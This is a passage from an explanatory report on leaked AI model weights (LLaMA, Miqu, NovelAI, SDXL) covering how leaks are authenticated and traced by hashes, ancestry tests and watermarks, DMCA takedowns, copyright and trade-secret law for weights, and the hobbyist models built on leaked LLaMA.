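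Still, a hobbyist who extracts the model from a personal phone to examine it privately has leaked it only in a technical sense, since the hobbyist already had the weights and could use them through the app. Publishing the weights is clearly a leak, because it gives the model to people who never installed the product, including competitors who could build it into their own. This is much closer to what happened with Miqu, where someone who was allowed to hold the files passed them on.

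Private extraction happens entirely on someone else's device, so a company that ships weights in a popular app should probably assume somebody has already extracted them.

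## How leaked files are authenticated and traced

When someone posts what looks like a proprietary model, it takes different evidence to establish whether the files are a working model, whose model it is, and who leaked it. For example, researchers confirmed within days that the leaked LLaMA files were genuine, but nobody outside Meta knows who leaked them.

Anyone with suitable hardware can easily check whether leaked files work by loading them and asking a few questions. A file of random numbers can be the right size and load without an error, but it would produce gibberish. A page of sensible text is therefore good evidence of a working model, though it does not show who made the model.

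### Comparing the files with an official copy

The best test of a leaked file's origin is to compare its hash with the official file's. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, like the checksums in Meta's download program. Changing a single bit gives a completely different hash, and with a modern hash function nobody can practically make a second file with the same one. If the hashes match, the files are identical.

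This test requires an official copy, or at least a hash from someone trustworthy. Meta had already sent official copies of LLaMA to approved researchers. The Verge reported that Matthew Di Ferrante had compared the leaked files with Meta's and found that they matched, but it did not describe his method.

A hash mismatch proves much less than a match, because converting a file to another format, quantizing it or training it for one more step changes the hash even though the model is nearly the same. Mistral could have used hashes to identify Miqu only if it had kept a hash of that exact quantized file.

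Matching hashes can't show who leaked a file if every recipient got the same one. If Di Ferrante used hashes to match the leaked weights to his official copy, and that copy came through a different link from the leaker's, then Meta had sent at least two recipients identical weights, with no mark to tell their copies apart. Meta would have needed other evidence to identify the leaker, such as the download link the leaker left in the torrent.

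### Clues from a model's design and answers

No outsider had an official copy of Miqu, so users looked for resemblances to other models. They could compare its architecture and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. An unusual architecture or tokenizer narrows down the candidates, but many models share common ones. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied 21 models that had the same architecture but came from six separate training runs. Miqu had the same architecture as Llama 2 70B, a model that anyone could download and retrain.

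Users also had weaker clues. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes Maxime Labonne wondering whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". *Where does Miqu come from?* (Gao, 2024) reports that posts on Hugging Face pointed out that Miqu had the same prompt format, the markers around a user's question, as Mistral Medium. But miqudev had written "Mistral" next to the prompt format in the model's description, and anyone can adopt a public format or choose a suggestive name.

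Some users found Miqu's answers similar to those of Mistral Medium, which was evidence that Miqu contained Mistral's weights. But a model distilled from Mistral Medium would also give similar answers, without containing any of those weights.

More systematic comparisons of answers have had mixed results. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) estimates how a model's answers change when the questions change slightly. Two sets of answers from OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o-mini had a similarity of 0.943, while three unrelated models scored about 0.50. Comparing a model with itself is the easiest case, and a quantized or retrained copy would be harder to recognize.

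Zhu and colleagues found that a simpler method, comparing the probabilities that models give to possible next tokens, was unreliable. By this measure, CodeLlama, which Meta made by further training Llama 2, differed from Llama 2 more than two separately trained models did.

Users correctly suspected that the leaked model was Mistral's, but their evidence couldn't rule out an imitation. Arthur Mensch's confirmation settled the question because Mistral could check its own records.

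### Comparing the weights themselves

Anyone who has the weights of two models can test whether one descends from the other. The test that Zhu and colleagues designed relies on the random numbers from which training starts. Each layer contains thousands of small units, and which unit ends up doing which job depends on those numbers. Further training adjusts the units but leaves them in the same order. The test has four steps:

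1. Take the weights of every unit in the same layer of both models.
2. Pair each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using each unit only once.
3. Check how closely the order of the paired units agrees.
4. Combine the results from all layers into a p-value, the probability of such close agreement if the models had started from separate random numbers.

For Miqu and Llama 2 70B, the p-value was too small for the software to represent, below about 10^−307. Two other models with 70 billion parameters had p-values of 0.571 and 0.539 when compared with Llama 2, as expected for unrelated models. Only quantized copies of Miqu had leaked, so the test detected the relationship despite the rounding of its weights.

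This confirms Mensch's statement that Miqu came from Llama 2, but it does not prove that Mistral did the retraining, since other companies could also have started from Llama 2. To prove its role, Mistral would have to compare the leaked file with its own unpublished original.

The test also correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 21 smaller models. One of these models had trained on another 750 billion tokens after the split. Someone could defeat this test and hide a model's ancestry by reordering the units, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second version that allows for reordering. The second version still worked when they replaced and retrained a large part of any one layer.

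But ancestry does not show whether someone has permission to use a copy. *SEAL* (2025) makes this objection to identifying models by their natural traits, which are the same in a customer's lawful copy and a stolen one. To trace a leak, the developer has to make each copy different before sending it out.

### A separate mark for each recipient

A developer can hide a different watermark in each recipient's weights and keep a list of who received which. If a copy leaks, the developer can read its watermark and look up who received that copy. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021), which predates the leaks of LLaMA and Miqu, describes a system called DeepMarks that did this for smaller neural networks.

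A mark of *b* bits can take 2^*b* different values. Nine bits give 512 and ten give 1,024, so a developer needs at least ten bits to tell 1,000 recipients apart.

Ten bits leave almost no room for error. The recipients would use 1,000 of the 1,024 possible codes, so a code with one wrong bit would belong to some other recipient about 98% of the time. Quantization and further training change the weights and can easily damage a few bits. Suppose that the developer has a 5% chance of misreading each bit. The chance of reading all ten correctly is:

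0.95^10 ≈ 60%

The developer can store each bit several times and use the value that most copies show. With three copies of each bit, or 30 bits in all, the chance of reading the whole code correctly rises to 93%, and with five copies, or 50 bits, it rises to 99%. Error-correcting codes can achieve the same reliability with fewer bits.

A watermark in a language model can hold enough data to identify which customer received a copy. *SEAL* describes a method that can hide up to 1,024 bits. Mistral had four customers in September 2023, so two bits would have been enough to tell them apart. Mensch said that the leaked copy was watermarked, but he did not say whether the watermark identified the customer or only showed that the model was Mistral's.

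### How well recent marks survive

Guo, Zhu and colleagues at Lenovo (2025), in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a watermarking method that requires no extra training. It alters a few rows of the table that turns tokens into numbers, so that multiplying certain weights together gives almost exactly zero. Only the developer knows which weights to multiply. The researchers tested the watermark on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and reported that it survived fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), quantization and pruning (deleting some of the weights).

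*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) cites the LLaMA and Mistral leaks as reasons to mark each licensee's copy. Its method is for models, such as gpt-oss, that use only a few of their experts for each token. The developer prepares 64 small changes to the weights, four for each of 16 positions in a code. To make a licensee's copy, the developer adds one change per position, which allows 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) different codes. When the developer enters a secret phrase, the model uses an expert that reveals part of the code.

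With access to the weights, Liu and colleagues identified every copy in tests with up to 10,000 simulated customers. With only a model's output text, they recovered 234 of 240 codes in full, using 128 questions per copy. They also read the correct code from the weights after quantization to 3 bits, and to 2 bits with two of the three quantization methods.

The evidence on fine-tuning is weaker. The developer could still read at least 98% of the code positions afterward, but the fine-tuning lasted only 300 steps with two examples each. Someone adapting a leaked model for real use might train it on far more than 600 examples. The marks also reduced the models' accuracy to 96.9% of its original level on average. One model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 67.4% to 62.7%, which a paying customer might well notice.

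Developers can also mark a model's behavior by training it to give unusual answers to secret questions, in pairs that researchers often call fingerprints. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) chose answers that made sense but the model would rarely have given, with an average probability of 1.4%. They added 24,576 pairs to Llama 3.1 8B without making it much worse, while an earlier method caused serious damage after 256.

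When Nasery and colleagues inserted 1,024 of these fingerprints, about 77% still worked after fine-tuning, compared with 9% when they used random answers and the same training precautions. A developer with hundreds of working fingerprints can still identify the model after losing a quarter of them.

Merging is another threat, because averaging a marked model with other models can dilute the mark. The method in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads a code over the answers to many questions and uses error correction to recover any that change. It identified every model after fine-tuning and still worked after merging, where several competing methods failed. The error correction also handled answers that changed after 4-bit and 8-bit quantization.

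These results mostly concern ordinary changes to a model, not deliberate attempts to avoid detection. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) showed that a determined host could evade ten recent fingerprinting methods, making 65% to 100% of the checks fail. This matters most when someone runs a stolen model as a hosted service and the developer can only query it. After a public leak like that of LLaMA or Miqu, the developer can download the file and inspect the weights.

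### When recipients combine their copies

Two recipients who compare their copies can see where the weights differ, and so where the marks may be. They can also average the weights, which produces a model that works about as well as the originals but carries a blend of both marks.

Suppose that two recipients have copies with the codes 0110 and 1010. Averaging their copies gives ½, ½, 1, 0, but averaging copies with the codes 1110 and 0010 gives the same result. The developer can tell that recipients combined their copies but not which pair did it, and could accuse two innocent customers.

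*BlackCATT* (2026), a study of models that several participants train together, found that simply giving each participant a different mark was not enough to trace such blends. Developers can choose the codes more carefully, so that a blend still resembles the codes that went into it more than anyone else's. This takes longer codes. Liu and colleagues tested codes of several lengths against groups that averaged their copies. The table shows the largest group in which they correctly identified at least one member every time:

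| Length of code | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 8 | 3 | none |
| 32 bits | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| 64 bits | 100 | 20 | 8 |

A 16-bit code has 65,536 values, enough to give each of 10,000 recipients a different one. Yet with that many recipients, the developer could not reliably trace even two people working together. The figure of 100 in the bottom row is weak evidence that tracing works, because all 100 recipients were in the group and any accusation would have been correct.

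Nasery, Hayase and colleagues dealt with the problem by giving some of the same fingerprints to several recipients. In their test with 2,048 copies of a model, each copy had a 24.3% chance of receiving any given fingerprint. If there are also 2,048 fingerprints, each copy gets about 500. Three people who run their copies side by side can refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree, but all three copies will agree on the fingerprints they share:

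2,048 × 0.243^3 ≈ 29

An innocent recipient's copy contains only about 7 of those 29, so the three stand out. Larger groups are much harder to catch. The number of fingerprints needed to guarantee success against a group of *K* people is proportional to 2^*K* × *K*^(*K*+1), which is about 20 times as many for three people as for two, and about 25 times as many for four as for three. Larger groups also have to pay to run more copies for every question. The researchers left the combination of collusion and fine-tuning to future work, although a group trying to avoid being traced could do both.

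### What tracing can deter

Even a perfectly readable mark identifies only a copy of the model, not the person who leaked it. If an intruder steals a customer's file and publishes it, the mark leads to the customer. *ZK-Trace* (2026) also warns that a mark doesn't prove who trained a model, since others can copy public marks. Someone who takes the developer's master copy, as NovelAI's intruder probably did, gets weights without any recipient's mark.

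With business customers, a mark usually narrows the search to one company. A developer could ask these customers to give each employee with access a separately marked copy. Four companies with 25 such employees each would need 100 distinct marks, which fit in seven bits before allowing for errors. But employees often share one copy on a company server, and in that case the developer has to rely on the customer's access records.

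A mark can deter a leak only if recipients know about it, expect it to survive and have something to lose. An employee might lose a job and a company might lose its contract, but an applicant who obtained the weights under a false name risks much less. The customer's employee who leaked Miqu published a watermarked copy anyway, perhaps without knowing about the mark. Mistral announced no penalty, which probably did little to discourage others.

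Tracing the leaker does not bring back the file. Even if Mistral knew which customer Miqu had come from, everyone who had downloaded the model still had it.

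## Takedown notices, copyright claims and platform removals

A developer that can't get a leaked file back can still ask websites to remove copies. In the United States, it usually sends a takedown notice under the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Anlatan, Meta and Stability AI all asked for removals, and the websites mostly complied. But a takedown notice is a claim of copyright, and no American court has directly ruled that a developer has a copyright in its weights.

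### How a takedown notice works

A website can face damages of up to $150,000 for a single claim of copyright infringement over a file that a user posted. The DMCA frees it from this risk if it follows the law's takedown procedure. A site therefore has a strong reason to remove material when a notice arrives, and little reason to find out who is right. GitHub handles notices in these steps:

1. The copyright owner checks that it owns the work and that the copy is unauthorized, then sends GitHub a notice.
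2. GitHub publishes the notice without personal details and sends the user a link to it.
3. If the complaint concerns only some of the files in a project, GitHub gives the user about one business day to change or delete them. If it concerns the whole project, GitHub disables the project without waiting.
4. The user may send a counter-notice, swearing to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake.
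5. GitHub passes the counter-notice to the owner and waits 10 to 14 days.
6. GitHub restores the material unless the owner shows that it has filed a lawsuit.

GitHub does not judge the dispute at any point. It checks only that the notice and counter-notice are complete.

Sending a counter-notice carries legal and privacy risks. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* requires users to give their name, address and telephone number, and to agree that the claimant can sue them in a US federal court. GitHub hides these details from the public but may pass them to the claimant. An anonymous leaker would therefore have to reveal their identity to the company looking for them. Someone who had only reposted the files might take the risk, and could argue that the claimant has no copyright in them. GitHub has received counter-notices on that ground.

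GitHub accepts these notices only for copyright complaints. A developer that considers its weights a stolen secret, but not a copyrighted work, would have to seek removal another way.

When GitHub disables a project, it does not automatically disable the project's forks (copies made by other users), so the copyright owner normally has to list each one. If the project and its forks number more than 100, the owner can instead state that it has reviewed a representative number and believes that all or most of them infringe.

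### Anlatan's notices

On November 12, 2022, five weeks after the NovelAI breach, Anlatan sent Google two notices about notebooks on Colab, a service that runs users' code on Google's computers. Anlatan said people were using the notebooks to distribute NovelAI's leaked checkpoints. It complained that Google's form would not accept Colab addresses, and each notice listed a Google Drive address instead.

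A Hugging Face user copied these details from Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices, into a post titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* ("anything-v3.0: suspected DMCA copyright infringement"). The user presented them as evidence against Anything V3, another anime model. Neither of the two notices mentions Anything V3, and other users replied that Anlatan had sent no notice about it. It is unclear whether Google removed the notebooks.

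Later that month, Anlatan asked GitHub to remove a project called ImageAI-4chan-lowvram-ver and 23 forks. The project's description linked to the leaked software, and one folder contained a copy of hydra, Anlatan's server code. Sixteen of the forks had "NovelAI" in their names where the original had "ImageAI", so the owner had probably renamed the project after those users copied it. GitHub contacted the owners of some or all of the projects before disabling anything.

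Anlatan chose its targets well. After the leak, NovelAI's best customers were people without a powerful graphics card. Colab let them use one of Google's cards, and the "lowvram" in the GitHub project's name refers to cards with little memory. Both gave potential subscribers a way to use the leaked model without paying Anlatan.

### Meta's notices

Meta began asking for removals within days of the LLaMA leak. In early March 2023, Clement Delangue of Hugging Face posted a staff message about one user's copy and warned others not to upload the weights. Vice reported that this copy was already offline.

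The takedown message that Vice attributed to GitHub almost certainly came from Hugging Face. It opens with "Company Meta Platforms, Inc has requested a takedown of this published model", which is nearly identical to the opening julien-c used on Hugging Face in *Legal issue(s)* when Stability AI complained about Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Meta's best-known notice went to GitHub on March 20 and concerned llama-dl, Shawn Presser's download program. OpSec Online wrote it for Meta. In it, Meta (2023) accused GitHub of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading and/or streaming" of its property and said nobody could "exhibit" it without permission. The wording probably came from a template for films or music. Meta identified the copyrighted work only by the name LLaMA and a link to the blog post announcing it.

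The notice included the sentence about a representative number of forks, so GitHub applied it to all 403 repositories in the network (llama-dl and its 402 forks). None of them needed to contain any weights, because llama-dl downloaded the files from Presser's Cloudflare storage. Meta would have had to complain to Cloudflare to get the files removed.

The affected user, presumably Presser, sent a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright protection. GitHub restored the material, and Meta does not seem to have taken further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarizes a Business Insider article. If GitHub followed its own rules, llama-dl was offline for at least ten days.

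In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) write that Meta eventually gave up as copies spread and people contested its notices. They cite only the March notice as evidence, which can't show what Meta did later, but their account is consistent with the restoration of llama-dl.

Meta had good reasons not to sue. The lawsuit would have been over a program that contained none of its weights, and the torrent would have stayed up. Meta also risked a ruling that weights have no copyright protection, which would have made its future notices much easier to challenge. Without such a ruling, it could keep sending notices to people who were unlikely to contest them.

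### Stability AI's requests and the survival of Miqu

When Stability AI complained about SDXL files in a user's Hugging Face repository, multimodalart made the repository private and offered to make it public again once the files were gone. The user was told to force-push the change, overwriting the repository's history so that nobody could recover the files from an earlier version. The repository also held other models, which would have stayed private if the user had refused. The user deleted the SDXL folder, and Hugging Face closed the case.

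Hugging Face was more cautious in the dispute between Stability AI and Runway over Stable Diffusion 1.5. While it waited for a formal legal request, the site only flagged the page as disputed and asked both companies to explain themselves in public. Stability AI later withdrew its complaint.

Mistral never publicly asked for Miqu's removal. A Hugging Face user did in *Ethical issue(s)*, arguing that leaving the model up would discourage companies from sharing their work. But a DMCA notice has to come from the owner or someone authorized to act for it, not from a concerned user. Miqu stayed online because Mistral chose to leave it up, so its survival isn't evidence of who owns weights.

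### The argument for copyright in weights

For a takedown notice about leaked weights to be valid, all of the following must be true:

1. A weight file is a kind of work that copyright can protect, such as a computer program or a compilation of data.
2. People working for the developer are its authors.
3. The file contains creative expression, and is more than a method for getting a result.
4. The developer owns the rights in that expression.
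5. The person who posted the file copied it without permission.

In a real leak the last of these is usually easy to show. The other four are all open to dispute.

The developer's best argument that weights are a kind of work that copyright protects is that they resemble compiled software. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a US appeals court held that copying object code infringes copyright even though people can't read it. A weight file is also a long string of numbers that a computer uses, and the leaker copies all of it.

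In *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, the Portuguese law scholar Sousa e Silva (2024) notes that weights are values, not text in a programming language, but that compiled code is also numerical and unreadable. The more serious difference is that weights have no human-written original, while compiled code, as Henderson and Lemley point out, is mostly a translation of something a person wrote.

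For authorship, the US Copyright Office requires that a person exercised "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its expressive elements. It compares someone who prompts an image generator to a customer instructing an artist, who then decides how to carry out the instructions. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training. Engineers choose the data, the architecture and the training method, but an automatic process sets billions of individual values.

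A developer could reply that its engineers have far more influence over a model than a user has over an AI-generated picture. They can select training texts to give a model a particular political viewpoint. But this shapes how the model behaves, and the engineers still don't choose the values of the weights. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats as an open question whether choosing data, algorithms and settings is enough to make someone the author of the weights.

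Even human authors can't use copyright to protect a method. The US Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection, and weights can be seen as instructions for turning an input into an output. Developers can answer that most of the cases about this exclusion involved people who copied a few functional parts of a program, such as its interface, and wrote the rest themselves, whereas someone who leaks a model copies all of it. This argument is much weaker for weights than for an ordinary program, because the rest of a program contains a programmer's creative choices and weights may contain none.

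Developers might instead claim that the weights are a protected compilation of the training data. American law protects a creative selection or arrangement of facts, though not the facts themselves. Henderson and Lemley doubt that collecting most of the public internet with automatic filters is creative enough. A small, carefully chosen set of examples for further training has a better chance of qualifying. Even then, the developer's rights would cover the selection of data, and a model would infringe them only if it were substantially similar to that selection.

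Ownership is also a difficulty for models built on other models. Mistral made Miqu by retraining Llama 2, so if copyright protected Llama 2's weights, Mistral could at most have owned what it added.

The authorship requirement is the weakest point in the developer's case, at least in the United States. The code that runs a model doesn't have this problem because people write most of it, so Anlatan had a much better copyright claim to hydra than to its checkpoints. For most developers, a claim to the code is little help, since many free programs can run the same weights.

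### Rulings and official opinions in 2025 and 2026

In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office reaffirmed that copyright requires human authorship (Neal & Leroy, *Taking a Closer Look*, 2026). People can still get protection for creatively arranging or modifying machine-made material, according to *AI and Copyright in the US* (2026). Courts in Washington, D.C. upheld the Office's refusal to register works made solely by machines, and by March 2026 the Supreme Court had declined to hear a challenge, according to *Artificial intelligence and copyright*.

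These decisions concern what AI models produce, such as pictures and text. A court could distinguish a model's weights, which engineers spend months trying to improve, from a picture that someone made with one prompt. But lawyers at Sidley Austin, in the US chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), consider weights unlikely to qualify for copyright. They found that by mid-2026 no US decision had squarely established that weights qualify. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) similarly states that there is no settled precedent and that weights are less likely to qualify than source code.

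A developer might have a stronger copyright claim in Britain, where the law, unlike US law, specifically protects computer-generated works that have no human author. The developer could try to use this protection for model weights, but a court would first have to accept that weights are a kind of work that copyright covers. AIMultiple reports that an official proposal would abolish the protection, but it remains in force unless Parliament changes the law.

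The clearest ruling in favor of a developer came from China and did not rest on copyright. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained a model on artists' hand-drawn pictures to turn users' photos and videos into cartoon characters. A company called Yiruike later offered a similar effect in its B612 app. On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found that the two models had highly similar architectures and layer data, and Yiruike failed to show substantial differences.

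The court upheld a judgment against Yiruike for unfair competition. It held that a model's structure and parameters "constitute competitive interests", as translated in China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025). According to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025), the court protected the model because Douyin had invested heavily in it and gained a commercial advantage from it. The court held that copyright law did not protect the model.

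This approach avoids the authorship problem, because the developer has to show investment and unfair conduct, not creativity. It should work well against a rival that puts leaked weights into a product, but would be much harder to use against hobbyists who share a torrent, since they are not competing with anyone.

### Claims about the training data

Several courts have considered whether a model's weights are an illegal copy of the books, pictures or music used to train it. If they are, the owners of those works might be able to stop people distributing the model, but the developer wouldn't gain any rights of its own.

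Court rulings so far differ on whether an AI model can itself infringe copyright. In November 2023, a California judge dismissed a claim by the novelist Michael Chabon and two other writers that LLaMA itself was an unauthorized work derived from their books, according to Knowing Machines' *Chabon v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the UK High Court rejected a claim that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy. By contrast, *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) cites a Munich court's preliminary ruling in July 2026, in a case against the AI music company Suno, as a reason for developers to check whether their model files pose a copyright risk. The EU's highest court is considering whether training a language model involves copying in the legal sense.

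Henderson and Lemley think a developer would be unwise to argue in a copyright claim that its weights contain a compressed copy of text it owns, so that anyone who copies the weights copies the text. Authors and musicians use the same argument against AI companies. A company that said its model stored its own documents would find it hard to deny that the model also stored other people's novels.

If a court found that a model contained protected songs, the songs' owner could send takedown notices for leaked copies with more confidence than the model's developer could. The owner could also demand the removal of official copies.

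### Trade secrets and contracts

Because copyright is doubtful, American developers mostly rely on trade secret law and contracts. According to Chambers, a trade secret must be valuable because others don't know it and can't easily find it out, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A trade secret doesn't need an author, so weights on a well-guarded server qualify easily.

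The developers in the leak cases would have had varying success arguing that their weights were secret. Anlatan has the strongest claim because it kept its model in private storage and sold only the pictures the model generated. Meta gave LLaMA to selected researchers, but it sent them links that anyone could use without logging in. Arthur Mensch's remark that Mistral had distributed its old model "quite openly" would have greatly helped a defendant. Stability AI could have claimed secrecy only for the few weeks before it planned to publish its weights.

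A trade secret claim works best against the person who took or leaked the files. It is harder to use against people who get the files later, because the developer generally has to show that those people knew, or should have known, that someone had obtained the secret improperly. In June 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's trade secret case against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Someone who downloads a torrent labeled as a leak would struggle to claim they didn't know its origin, but someone who later downloads a model merged from five others may not know that one of them was leaked.

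A trade secret claim also weakens with time, even against people who knew the weights were leaked. Once anybody can download the weights, their value no longer depends on secrecy. A developer that reacts quickly may persuade a court that the secret survived a brief exposure, so a prompt takedown request can have legal value even if the file keeps spreading. Meta would have struggled to make that argument by March 20, when LLaMA had been available by torrent for about two and a half weeks.

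A contract can forbid a recipient to share the weights, regardless of who wrote them or how secret they are. Stability AI, Meta and probably Mistral could have sued whoever broke their terms, if they had identified the right person and thought a lawsuit worth the cost. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and people who download the file from a stranger usually haven't accepted any terms. Henderson and Lemley note that people often repost models with the license changed or missing.

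Copyright law may also block an American developer's contract claim against someone who did agree to its terms. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and contracts fall under state law. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a contract, reasoning that it bound only the two parties while copyright binds everyone. Henderson and Lemley report that some other courts have recently become less willing to enforce contracts that create copyright-like rights where none exist.

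A clause that only forbids distributing copies is vulnerable because it closely resembles a right that copyright law already provides. A promise to keep a file confidential is probably safer, because the developer then has to prove a breach of trust as well as copying. Developers that give weights to business customers would be wise to include both.

Despite these gaps, AI companies are filing more trade secret suits, partly because they have so few other legal protections for their technology, according to lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. The usual defendants are competitors and former employees, who have known addresses and money, both of which people who share a torrent often lack.

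### Meta's notice to the Heretic project

A more recent notice concerned weights that Meta had published on purpose. In May 2026, Heretic, a free software project that removes the refusals trained into language models, announced that a firm representing Meta had sent it a legal notice about its modified versions of Llama. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* and AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* report that the project removed those models from every repository it controlled.

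These reports seem to rely on the project's own announcement, and the notice itself does not appear to be public. *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* suggests that Meta may have objected under its Llama license, which allows people to modify the model but restricts some uses. That is plausible, since Meta could hardly complain that the project had obtained the weights illegally. Meta's Llama 3 license says that users own their modifications, subject to Meta's rights in the original. The dispute was therefore about the conditions on an authorized copy and is not evidence of a leak.

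The Heretic Project was probably being sarcastic when it said it was "recanting" and wrote of leaving AI to "those who have always known what is best for humanity," though Techyon takes both statements at face value. The project complied with Meta's notice, but it opened a later discussion with the words of Giordano Bruno, whom the Inquisition burned as a heretic in 1600, and planned ways to keep its models available if a host removed them.

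### What the removals achieved

Takedown requests worked on people and organizations that had something to lose. Hugging Face took down copies of LLaMA and SDXL, the user with the SDXL folder deleted it, and the Heretic project withdrew its Llama models. GitHub disabled 403 repositories after a single notice that took a contractor an hour, but most of them were copies of the same short program.

The takedown requests hardly affected the supply of leaked files, because no host can disable a torrent. The LLaMA torrent had been circulating for more than two weeks when Meta complained about llama-dl. Eleven weeks after that complaint, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world" (quoted in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Hawley's office, 2023).

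Removals did make leaked models less convenient for casual users to get. How much this was worth depends on how long the developer still needed to keep casual users away:

| Leaked model | First known removal request | Free release of the same or a better model | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's anime model | November 12, 2022 | August 20, 2024 (same model) | 21 months |
| LLaMA | Early March 2023 | July 18, 2023 (Llama 2) | About 19 weeks |
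| SDXL 0.9 | Summer 2023 | July 26, 2023 (SDXL 1.0) | At most about 5 weeks |

Stability AI gained the least from takedowns. It would have lost little by ignoring the leaked copies of SDXL, because it was about to release a better version for free.

Meta's takedown requests could have protected LLaMA's noncommercial terms for about four months. Meta then offered Llama 2 for commercial use to organizations with up to 700 million monthly users (Fortune, 2023), so most companies had no reason to use a leaked copy. Even before that, companies with lawyers were avoiding the leaked model because of its license. The hobbyists who ignored the license were also the most likely to know where to find a torrent, so the requests probably kept LLaMA from very few of the people Meta was worried about.

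Anlatan had the most to gain from takedowns because it was selling subscriptions to the leaked model, and anyone who gave up on a broken notebook might pay for the official service. Some copies could stay online as long as the free version was more trouble to use than the paid one.

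## What the leaks changed for developers, users and policy

People ran the leaked models, made derivatives by training the weights further or merging them with other models, and wrote software that stayed in use after the leaked models were obsolete. Some of this would have happened without any leak, because approved researchers had the same files and other developers were about to publish their own models.

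### Running LLaMA at home

On March 11, 2023, nine days after the LLaMA leak, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reported running the 7B version on a MacBook Pro. He used llama.cpp, a new program by Georgi Gerganov that could store each weight in 4 bits, which shrank the file from 13 GB to 4 GB. Willison's laptop had 64 GB of memory, but a 4 GB file also fits in the memory of much cheaper machines.

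A Google researcher's leaked memo, which SemiAnalysis published as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), includes a timeline of this work. According to the memo, on March 12 Artem Andreenko got LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyists' computer about the size of a bank card. The Pi had too little memory to hold the model, so it kept fetching weights from storage and was too slow to be practical. The memo wrongly dates Gerganov's MacBook version to March 18, a week after Willison had used it.

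Without the leak, an approved researcher could still have written a program like llama.cpp, but few people could have used it with LLaMA because Meta didn't invite applications from hobbyists. By January 2024, miqudev could publish Miqu in llama.cpp's format and expect many people to know how to run it.

### Models built on LLaMA

On March 13, eleven days after the leak, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that they had trained to follow instructions. According to VentureBeat, Meta had given Stanford access to the weights for the project, so Alpaca did not result from the leak.

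A programmer called Eric Wang then showed how to do the same training within hours on one RTX 4090, a gaming card. His version, alpaca-lora, left Meta's weights as they were and trained an adapter. For each table of weights *W* that it adjusts, this kind of adapter has two thin tables, *B* and *A*, whose product the software adds to the original:

*W*′ = *W* + *B* × *A*

In LLaMA 7B, such a table can have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they have 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many. Leaving most of the model's tables unchanged reduces the number further.

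People could share an adapter without sharing LLaMA. The Google researcher thought this made adapters independent of Meta's license. But an adapter is useless without the original weights, and anyone Meta hadn't approved had to get those from the leak.

The memo's timeline covers several more derivatives from the next five weeks:

| Model | Date in 2023 | What its makers added | Reported training cost |
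|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | March 13 | Training to follow instructions | not given |
| GPT4All | March 25 | A chat model, offered alongside others in one place | $100 |
| LLaMA-Adapter | March 28 | Instructions and pictures, in one hour of training | not given |
| Vicuna | March 30 | Training on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted | $300 |
| Koala | April 3 | Training on freely available dialogue | $100 |
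| Open Assistant | April 15 | Training on people's ratings of answers | not given |

The memo dates Vicuna to March 19, but its makers' announcement is dated March 30.

Of these groups, only Alpaca's makers are known to have had Meta's permission to use the weights. Vicuna came from researchers at several universities and Koala from Berkeley. Academics could apply for access, so both groups may well have had permission too. The leak is more likely to have influenced projects like alpaca-lora, which people without institutional backing could copy at home.

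The costs in the table leave out the most expensive part, which Meta had paid for. Training LLaMA 65B would have cost about $2 million at rental prices, and the cost of training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The 13B model behind Vicuna therefore cost about:

$2 million × (13.0 ÷ 65.2) × (1.0 ÷ 1.4) ≈ $285,000

That is nearly a thousand times the $300 that Vicuna's makers spent.

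### Google's "no moat" memo

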